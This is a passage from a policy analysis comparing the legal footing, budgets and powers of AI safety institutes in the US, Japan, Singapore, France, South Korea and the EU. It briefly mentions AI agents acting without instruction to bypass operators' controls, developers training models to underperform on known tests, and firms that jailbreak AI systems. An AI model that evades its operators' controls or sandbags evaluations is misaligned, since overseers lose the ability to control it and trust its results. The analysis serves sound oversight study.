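The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and Homeland Security had 60 days to design all this. The Department of War was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who would act through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* overstates NIST's role by listing it with the NSA and CISA as a builder of the benchmark. NIST has only a right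 to be consulted on the design, and the order lists no one from Commerce among the people the NSA director must consult on the determination itself.

Participation is voluntary. Trump included a clause under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not repeal powers that officials hold under other laws, such as the export controls that the Department of Commerce invoked in its letter to Anthropic. A later order could remove the clause.

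Companies may still feel they have little choice but to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden, note that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but a developer who does so may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that an administration could use this discretion against companies it was in conflict with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

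Trump had nearly signed an earlier version in late May, and reports differ on what was in it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the draft "nearly identical" to the final order, which implies that it was voluntary too. According to Tom's Hardware, an early unsigned draft would have made the scheme mandatory. Mondaq describes the cut in the access period from 90 days to 30 as the most significant change, which suggests that the administration had not also dropped a legal obligation. All three accounts would be roughly right if there were at least two drafts, a mandatory one in the spring and a voluntary one with a 90-day period in May, but this is a guess.

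### An unpublished framework

The three departments met their 1 August deadline, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. An official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry that week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

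More than a month later the text was still secret, the same broadcaster reported on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. The government responded with 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed the text only "very partly". The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

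The framework exists, but the White House did not publish it in August or in the weeks that followed. Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because developers who knew the tests in advance could train a model to do badly on them. The reason for keeping the terms of a voluntary arrangement secret is less clear. Unless the terms are published, outsiders cannot tell what a company promises when it joins or whether it can leave freely.

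### Moving the work without moving the centre

President Trump cannot move NIST's statutory AI functions to another department the way British Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved UK AISI. Congress assigned those functions to NIST, and the president's power to transfer statutory functions between agencies by reorganisation plan lapsed in 1984. Trump can still give new work to other bodies, and he did so repeatedly in 2026.

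The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter most for cybersecurity. CAISI's remit covered unclassified evaluations, so using a classified benchmark moved the decision outside that remit, whether or not anyone intended that. In the same month, Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to send instructions on AI in national security to fifteen senior officials, who did not include the commerce secretary.

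On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. They committed to evaluating their own models, to independent outside audits and to board oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Outside audits could do some of what CAISI does, but a government tester may know secrets about weapons or foreign hackers that a private auditor does not. The accord is not legally enforceable, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were complying.

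Trump also signed an order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies, "to the maximum extent permitted by law", to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Trump could not change the words of statutes, so the order exempts them and for now gives the new term the old statutory definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second new name in about sixteen months. Neither change needed a vote in Congress.

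On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. The other members Trump named run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering work, and none of them is from the Department of Commerce.

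The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported charter also covers whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Force can recommend such a requirement but lacks the legal authority to create it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. TechRadar reported that officials may extend the Force's work or transfer it elsewhere after the 120 days, so its future is at the president's discretion.

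### What the centre does now

The centre still tests frontier models and also writes guidance. In October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that they cover cases where AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, act without instruction in ways that bypass their operators' controls. Under the practices, developers should watch for such behaviour, shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before the agent resumes work, and notify the government. This guidance is close to what NIST has done in cybersecurity for decades, and it fits the 2020 Act well.

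The centre has much less influence over decisions about particular models. Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved in the administration's decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre had apparently tested one of the Anthropic models days before the model went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but its evaluations seem to have made little difference. Although its staff includes some of the best technical people in Washington, no one in government or industry is legally required to listen to them.

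In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and NIST's director is now the centre's acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. None of this broke a statute, because no statute gives the centre's director a fixed term or requires the centre to publish anything.

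CAISI's budget remains small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. The difference probably comes mainly from whether the loan is counted.

The centre is still formally part of NIST, but its position there is now uncertain in practice. On 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to poor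 coordination with the Department of Commerce and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the arrangement was informal. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre might gain attention and money from being closer to the president, much as UK AISI did from its links with Downing Street. Both could happen. The centre's findings had little effect while it reported only to Commerce, and staff who report informally to the White House have no statute to cite if someone there asks them to change a result.

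## Japan, Singapore and France: institutes housed in existing bodies

CAISI relies on the statute of NIST, which is also part of the Department of Commerce. Japan, Singapore and France housed their institutes in less closely related bodies that governments had set up earlier for other purposes: a Japanese IT agency, a Singaporean university and four French organisations. None of the three institutes has legal personality, so a host organisation hires each institute's researchers and makes commitments to developers on the institute's behalf.

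An institute cannot do more than its host's founding law allows, so its powers depend on which law governs the host and whether that law covers AI testing. The body that employs the institute's staff often does not direct their work.

### Japan: a secretariat inside the IT agency

Fumio Kishida, then Prime Minister of Japan, asked for an institute in December 2023, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office paper on strengthening it. The institute opened in February 2024. Its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, told Mynavi News that setting it up took about a month and a half from Kishida's announcement (*日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*, 2026). The government could move that fast because it could place the institute in an existing body without passing a bill.

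The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) hosts Japan's institute and is governed by two Acts. A 1999 Act sets the general rules for "incorporated administrative agencies", public bodies that have their own legal personality and work at arm's length from ministries. A minister sets such an agency's objectives for several years at a time, appoints its head and judges the results. The Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, from 1970, lists IPA's functions, which include running the national examinations for IT engineers, working on cybersecurity and, since a 2025 amendment, investing public money in makers of advanced chips. The list does not mention testing AI models, but it includes technical evaluation of how secure and reliable information systems are, which is probably broad enough to cover such testing.

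A steering committee, not IPA, decides what the institute works on, according to AISI Japan's July presentation *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). The institute's director chairs the committee, and its members include officials from the ministries. The committee sits below a council of twelve ministries and agencies, with five research bodies, that works out the government's policy on AI safety. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the Japanese government, runs the council. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency supervise IPA itself.

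The committee's rules are a two-page administrative document, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), which IPA and the institute issued together. The committee meets about once a month and a smaller group about once a week. If the ministries need to settle a matter among themselves, the institute's secretariat asks the Cabinet Office for help. IPA and the institute could rewrite these rules without the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

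The Cabinet Office calls the institute a "public third-party body" that checks AI from an expert and neutral position. It is a third party to developers but hardly to the government, since twelve parts of the government steer it and several of them second staff to it. The director, Akiko Murakami, is a former IBM researcher who remains a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. Digital Watch reported that many of the institute's members also work there part-time while keeping posts in industry.

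### What the AI Promotion Act asks of companies

Japan passed its first general law on AI in May 2025, fifteen months after the institute was founded. The law, commonly called the AI Promotion Act, took full effect on 1 September that year, according to the Cabinet Office's page on it, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The Act set up an AI headquarters of the Prime Minister and the whole cabinet and requires the government to write an AI Basic Plan, but it does not mention the institute.

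Its approach to companies came from an expert panel that reported in December 2024. Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024) reported that the panel wanted legal regulation only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. The panel also wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies to provide information.

The Act follows that advice closely. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI in their products or operations to cooperate with the state's measures. Article 16 requires the state to gather information about AI and analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. The state can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". But the Act contains no penalties. A company that ignores an inquiry breaches its duty to cooperate, yet faces no consequence except perhaps bad publicity.

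Japan's government had chosen to rely on cooperation, but in November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group recorded that some businesses had not cooperated with state inquiries under Article 16. The group noted this in a draft outline for revising the Act and did not name the businesses or describe the inquiries, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The inquiries were not necessarily requests to test a model, so this does not prove that any company turned the institute away.

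### The 2026 plan and the draft amendment

Japanese politicians already considered the institute too small. It had about 20 full-time staff and 10 who also held other posts, Hiramoto told Mynavi News in February 2026, compared with roughly 200 at UK AISI. In December 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had asked the government to use the British institute as the benchmark for Japan's. In its urgent proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), the party said it wanted developers worldwide to commission the Japanese institute to evaluate their frontier models before release. The institute would at first rely on other agencies and private firms for the technical work, and later do it alone. This would be a large change, since it had mainly produced guides, comparisons of standards and testing tools.

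Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed governments. In the new plan, the government promises to strengthen the institute "fundamentally" (Jiji Press, *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」＝ＡＩ計画、技術革新受け改定*). Under a June draft, the institute would evaluate the cyber capabilities of models and seek access to the newest ones through their developers and foreign governments (Asia Today, *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*).

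The institute now has a place in a plan that a statute requires the government to produce. But the cabinet decides what the plan contains, and it rewrote the first version after about seven months. The plan also cannot oblige an American company to show anyone a model.

The proposed amendment to the Act could partly change that. On 27 November a government panel presented the outline of a bill that would strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties (Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*). The bill would cover providers of high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk there, wherever they are based. They would have to take safety measures against misuse such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological terrorism, and report serious harm.

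The government would first recommend that a company correct a problem, then order it to do so if it had no good reason for refusing. Only a company that defied the order, or a demand for a report, would face a penalty. The working group called such penalties "indirect" because they punish a company for refusing to answer the state, not for how it developed or used its AI. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), the newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), though the official outline gives no figure. That would be a small sum for the largest developers, which might worry more about being seen to defy a government order.

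The working group also listed a wider role for the institute among the five matters that the law should settle, but the extent of that role is undecided. Infobae reports that the institute might carry out technical investigations, and that the panel has not decided whether officials need the power to inspect companies' premises. Under this design, the institute would gain a place in statute, but the government would hold the power to give orders. The government plans a public consultation and may submit the bill in the Diet's ordinary session of 2027.

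Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and asked for a system in which several countries would accept one evaluation of a model. Google asked that the law impose no duties before a service launches (日本時事新聞), the stage at which safety institutes most want to test models.

### Singapore: a university centre with a new title

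Singapore's institute took even less setting up, because the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designated an existing research centre as the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, a day after the Seoul statement. NTU, the university that hosts the centre, announced the decision in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

The centre was then almost two years old. IMDA had appointed Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in 2022 to set it up for research on "trust technologies" such as privacy protection and digital identity (EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*). Its funding of S$50 million, from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the state's research funder, started in October 2022 (Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*). The grant pays for the whole centre, and its funders agreed to it well before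 the Bletchley summit, so Digital Watch is misleading when it lists the S$50 million as the safety institute's funding. It is hard to tell how much of the grant goes to testing AI.

NTU is a non-profit company with its own legal personality, and a 2005 Act governs its relations with the state. That Act does not deal with AI testing, but a university hardly needs special permission to do research. IMDA, the institute's closest partner in government, is a statutory board, a public corporation that Parliament created through the Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016. It promotes Singapore's technology and media industries and regulates telecoms and broadcasting. Its binding powers are in other fields and were not designed for obtaining an unreleased AI model, and the designation did not pass any of them on to the institute.

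NTU runs the centre day to day. Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes the institute as working "in partnership with" IMDA, but the phrase understates the role of IMDA, which chose the host, gave it the title and provides part of the money.

In practice the institute does the research and model testing, and IMDA handles most of the work that businesses see. IMDA has a testing framework and toolkit, AI Verify, and a non-profit subsidiary named after the toolkit. In May 2026 the subsidiary announced a scheme to accredit private firms that test AI systems. The Straits Times described the scheme as the first in Asia (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). In October IMDA launched a starter kit for testing AI agents. The institute contributed to the kit, as did government agencies and more than twenty companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft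 (The Straits Times, *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*).

Other government bodies also sign Singapore's agreements with AI developers. IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft in June 2026 on developing ways to test models (The Straits Times, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic signed one in October with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, agreeing to technical exchanges on evaluating its models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The institute was not a party to either memorandum, although Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann spoke at the October signing of working with AI safety institutes.

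### France: four bodies and no new one

France took part in the institutes' network from its first meeting, in November 2024, but did not launch its own institute, INESIA, until 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. The government's announcement, reproduced in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l'Institut national pour l'évaluation*, said that INESIA would bring together national bodies "without creating a new legal structure". LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) states that the institute has no legal status, will mostly give advisory opinions and is not an authority.

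French ministers have more power than American ones to organise government bodies without a statute. The French constitution lists the subjects that need a statute and leaves the rest, including most of the internal organisation of the state, to government decrees. The government had used decrees to create or organise three of the four bodies that make up INESIA.

| Body | Legal form | Main founding text | What it brings |
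|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Part of the state, under the defence and security secretariat | Decree of 2009 | Cybersecurity and the testing of security products |
| Inria | Public research institute with legal personality | Decree of 1985 | Computer science research |
| LNE | Public commercial body with legal personality | Consumer-protection law of 1978 | Measurement and product testing |
| PEReN | Part of the state, under the economy, culture and digital ministers | Decree of 2020 | Data analysis for regulators |

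These texts were not written with frontier models in mind. LNE has come closest to the subject in practice, and reports having carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems (LNE (2025)). A 2021 law gives PEReN its own limited power to collect publicly accessible data from online platforms for research. This helps it study what platforms already show the public, but not unreleased models.

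The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) steer INESIA together. The Secretariat reports to the Prime Minister and is ANSSI's parent body, while the DGE handles PEReN's administration and finances. The pairing reflects INESIA's two jobs of protecting national security and supporting an industry.

The members worked for a year without a roadmap. Their roadmap for 2026 and 2027 has eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*. ANSSI leads one on the security of products that contain AI, in which outside auditors would carry out penetration tests. Others concern detectors for AI-generated content and ways of evaluating AI agents. The most ambitious would assess systemic risks independently of AI developers. For the most serious of these risks, such as offensive hacking and biological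 or nuclear weapons, LeMagIT notes that outsiders generally have to accept the developers' own judgement.

Several INESIA projects support French enforcement of the EU's AI Act, though INESIA has no enforcement role itself. The economy ministry's consumer-protection and enterprise directorates (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025) drafted a scheme that divides enforcement among existing regulators. The data-protection authority, CNIL, would police several banned practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. The labour directorate would check machines, and DGCCRF would check toys. INESIA is to give these regulators, at least sixteen of them, tools for evaluating AI systems. But the European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models, so the French regulators' powers mostly concern products that use AI, not the frontier models that safety institutes focus on.

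Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, said in November 2026 that evaluation depends on developers agreeing to share information such as a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. In Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L’Inria doit faire de la recherche*, he argued that scientific credibility and their own test benches would bring researchers closer to the companies by giving developers a reason to talk to them. This is a sensible strategy for a body that can't require developers to cooperate, but it means that French researchers must first build something good enough to interest the companies they want to examine.

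An institute might benefit if its host gained stronger powers, but ANSSI's case suggests that this route may be slow. A cybersecurity bill would put ANSSI in charge of checking some 15,000 organisations, which would have to report incidents within 24 hours. Members of parliament have added software publishers in committee, so AI companies might be covered too. France should have had such a law by October 2024, but the National Assembly took the bill off its agenda again in October 2026, the day before the debate (Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*). Even if the bill passes, its duties would concern a company's own security and would not give INESIA a right to test the company's models.

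### What a host makes easier and harder

An institute can be set up faster inside an existing body because the staff rules, payroll and offices are already there. The host also has people whom a new unit would struggle to recruit. Some of ANSSI's security specialists would probably not have moved to a new institute, and INESIA did not require them to move.

Housing an institute in existing bodies makes it harder for the institute to build its own team. Officials on secondment to the Japanese institute eventually return to their ministries and take what they have learned with them. The French institute's researchers still work for four employers, each with its own priorities and pay. Money and political attention probably explain UK AISI's much larger staff better than legal form does, but using existing bodies may make it easier for a government to announce an institute while giving it little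 funding.

Budgets are hard to follow for a related reason. A host can absorb an institute's costs, which protects the institute when its own funding is late or small. It also hides them. Singapore's institute shares a grant with research on privacy and digital identity, and INESIA's work is spread over four organisations. When France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to cooperate on evaluating advanced models, they specified neither projects nor money, as Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) pointed out. (The same article calls INESIA a "future" institute, eighteen months after its launch. This is probably a slip, but an understandable one.)

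How well an institute can protect confidential information depends on its host. ANSSI handles classified material and IPA receives reports of unpatched software flaws, so both have rules and practices for keeping information confidential. A university is less suited to holding an unreleased model because its researchers build careers by publishing. A contract can address that, but the institute cannot sign it. When the Singaporean and French institutes agreed to work together in May 2025, two ministers signed the joint statement (PR Newswire's *Singapore's MERaLiON, Southeast Asia's empathetic Large Language Model, Breaks New Ground* (2025)). To find out who is responsible for a leak, a developer has to look to the host or the ministry, and in France possibly to several of them.

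Independence is the hardest to judge. A separate host puts some distance between the testers and a minister, who can set IPA's objectives or stop renewing NTU's grant but does not run either body day to day. However, all three countries chose hosts or supervisors that also promote the industry. IPA invests in chip makers, and IMDA exists partly to help Singapore's technology sector grow. The French DGE supports businesses, helps to steer INESIA and, under the draft scheme, would coordinate the strategy for enforcing the AI Act.

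The Singaporean state has a more direct financial interest. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in 2025 and led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, eight months before the ministry signed its memorandum on evaluating Anthropic's models. There is no sign that this has affected any test, but outsiders would find it hard to check because no statute requires any of the three institutes to publish its findings.

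## South Korea and the European Union: what a statute adds

South Korea also housed its institute in an existing body, but its parliament, the National Assembly, then wrote the institute into law. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, set up an AI Office by its own decision. The EU's legislature then gave the Commission powers over AI companies, which it exercises through the office.

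### An institute older than its law

In October 2024 the South Korean government decided to put its AI safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded research body with its own legal personality. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reports that officials had visited Britain, the United States and Japan to study their institutes, and planned three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology.

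The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it would lead the country's research on risks such as misuse and loss of control. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, also promised to help Korean AI companies reduce the risks that hold back their competitiveness, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. He called the institute "collaborative", which was accurate because it could work with companies only through cooperation.

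The day before the opening, a committee of the National Assembly merged nineteen AI bills into one. The Assembly passed the AI Framework Act (also translated as the AI Basic Act) on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The legislators were in a hurry. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) quotes the chairman of the Assembly's judiciary committee, who wanted to pass the bill first and fix it later, "with the passenger doors open". Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is a critic of the Act and sits on the presidential council that has asked for changes to it, but the quotation comes from the committee's minutes.

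South Korea's government had already opened its AI safety institute, hired a director and joined the international network before any of the AI Basic Act's provisions were in force. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, correctly dates the institute to before the Act. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrongly introduces the Act as the law that establishes the institute, as does the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

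### What Article 12 provides

Under Article 12 of the Act, the science minister "may operate" an AI safety institute. Because the Act permits an institute but does not require one, a future minister could close it without breaking the law. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is much safer from closure because it has ten years of statutory protection.

The article then lists the institute's tasks. It is to identify and analyse risks, and to research safety policy, evaluation methods, and technology and standards. It is also to cooperate with other countries and support the safety of the large AI systems that Article 32 covers. The government can add tasks by decree. A research institute could do all the listed tasks without a statute, and none of them obliges a company to take part.

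The law's list of tasks still has some value. When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute, nobody could settle whether he had also changed its remit, because no Act defined that remit. A Korean minister who told the institute to stop studying evaluation methods would contradict a published law, which members of the Assembly could cite. The law protects the institute less against a minister who leaves its tasks alone but cuts its budget.

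In practice the institute interprets its role broadly. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* includes a consulting service on AI safety, assessments of the impact of AI technology and work on risks to national security. The Act does not apply to AI developed and used only for defence or security, but this exemption concerns systems built for the military and the intelligence services. The institute can still study whether a commercial chatbot would help someone attack a power grid.

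*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, proposed amending Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use. Even then, the institute would need a separate right of access to test a system whose developer refused to cooperate.

### The safety duties on large models

The Act's binding powers are in other articles and belong to the science ministry. Article 32, the one that concerns frontier models, requires the companies it covers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to set up a way of monitoring and responding to accidents, and to send the results to the ministry. It does not require them to give anyone the model.

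These duties apply to a system only if it meets three tests, which the government set by decree. Its training must have used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps researchers count to measure computing work. It must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

It is unclear whether any model met all three tests when the law took effect. The government believed that none did, in Korea or abroad, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put two American models well above the computing threshold, xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. The two accounts are compatible, because these are outsiders' estimates and a model could meet the computing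 test but fail one of the others. But if the ministry reads the risk test narrowly enough, the world's first safety duties for frontier models could apply to no existing model.

Park further objects that the threshold counts only the computing used in training. Developers now also improve results by letting a model do more computing while it works on an answer. Two models with the same training could therefore differ considerably in capability, and a developer could make a model more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold.

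### Investigations, orders and a small fine

Article 40 lets the science minister open an investigation after learning of a possible breach or receiving a complaint. The duties it covers include the safety duties for large models, the duty to label AI-generated content, and the duty to make AI safe in sensitive fields such as medicine and hiring. Officials can then inspect a company's premises, examine its records and compel it to submit data, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains. If they find a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

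No safety institute among the seven has powers like these. But a company that defies the minister can be fined at most 30 million won, about $20,000. Nikkei reported a maximum fine about thirty times as high for Japan's draft amendment, and even that would be small for a leading developer.

The ministry also cannot fine a developer over the safety of a large model until the developer has ignored an order. A developer that did no risk assessment would first be ordered to do one, and would face a fine only if it refused. The Korea Herald reported that ignoring an order was the only ground for a fine. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide, lists two others, neither of which concerns the safety of large models: failing to tell users that a product relies on AI, and failing to appoint a representative in the country when the law requires one.

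The Act does better on a problem that every institute outside the United States faces: most of the important developers are foreign. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if its business there is large enough, for example a million daily users. The representative's duties include submitting the results of the company's safety measures to the ministry. OpenAI and Google met the criteria at the start, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

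The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would advise companies instead of using its powers to investigate or punish them. The Korea Herald describes the suspension as complete, while Park reports an exception for serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. The period runs until at least January 2027, and officials have left open an extension.

### Where the institute comes in

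The minister, not the institute, has the power to open an investigation, demand data or issue an order. DLA Piper points out that the minister is also responsible for running the institute, so the people who can compel a company and the people who can test its model answer to the same person. The Act also has an article on delegating authority and entrusting tasks, which may allow the ministry to give the institute some technical work, such as checking the reports that companies submit.

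The institute has already had some influence on what the law means. In January 2025 the ministry asked several public bodies to draft guidelines on different parts of the Act, and assigned the institute the guidelines on the safety of large models. The ministry and ETRI published them on the day the Act took effect. Companies that want to know what counts as a sufficient risk assessment will start there. But guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park considers the obligations in these broad and ambiguous.

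The Korean institute has the firmest legal basis of the seven but is among the weakest in practice. It most obviously lacks staff. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (September 2026) reports that only six of its employees do technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The comparison may be a little unfair, because 200 is close to other estimates of UK AISI's entire staff. The Korean institute also trailed the British, American and Japanese ones in funding and computing power. If the ministry ordered a developer to hand over its safety data, it would have about six people to analyse it.

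South Korea's legislative changes in 2026 have mostly concerned matters other than the safety institute's mandate. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that amendments in effect since 21 July require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy. The amendments also provide support for people who have difficulty using AI. Industry was still asking how to tell which systems counted as "high-impact", the Act's term for AI in sensitive fields.

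On 6 November the government adopted a framework for future AI laws, described in Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026). Ministries are to use the Framework Act and other existing laws where they can, and propose separate legislation only for gaps such as defence and security. This makes the Framework Act the most likely place for any new power over frontier models.

### The European office and the Commission behind it

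The Commission created the European AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, as part of its department for digital policy. This was an executive act, much like the ministerial announcements in London and Ottawa. The EU's AI Act followed in June. It is a regulation, a type of EU law that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt together and that binds companies directly in every member state.

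The legislators kept the office within the Commission instead of making it a separate agency. The AI Act defines the office by reference to the Commission's decision and provides that any mention of the office means the Commission. The office has no legal personality. The powers below belong to the Commission, which must entrust the work to the office but remains free to organise its own staff. The Commission could rename the office or merge it with another unit, much as British and American ministers have done with theirs, without weakening those powers.

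The Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many tasks. All providers must, for instance, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities could cause large-scale harm, and stricter duties then apply. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the Korean threshold. Its developer can argue that the model is nonetheless safe enough to be exempt from the stricter duties, and the Commission can extend them to models that used less computing.

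Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties resemble those in Korea's Article 32. The larger difference between the two laws is the Commission's power to act when it doubts a developer's account.

### From a question to a recall

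The office will usually begin by asking for information. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, a formal conversation that involves no order. The Commission can then request the documentation the developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. A developer can dispute the request in court, but it can't simply choose to stop cooperating.

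If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when the Commission's panel of independent scientists has raised an alert. The Commission can demand access through an API, the interface through which other software uses a model, or by further technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute had this power in mind for Canada when it wrote about compelling access, and it comes closest to making a safety institute's work compulsory for developers.

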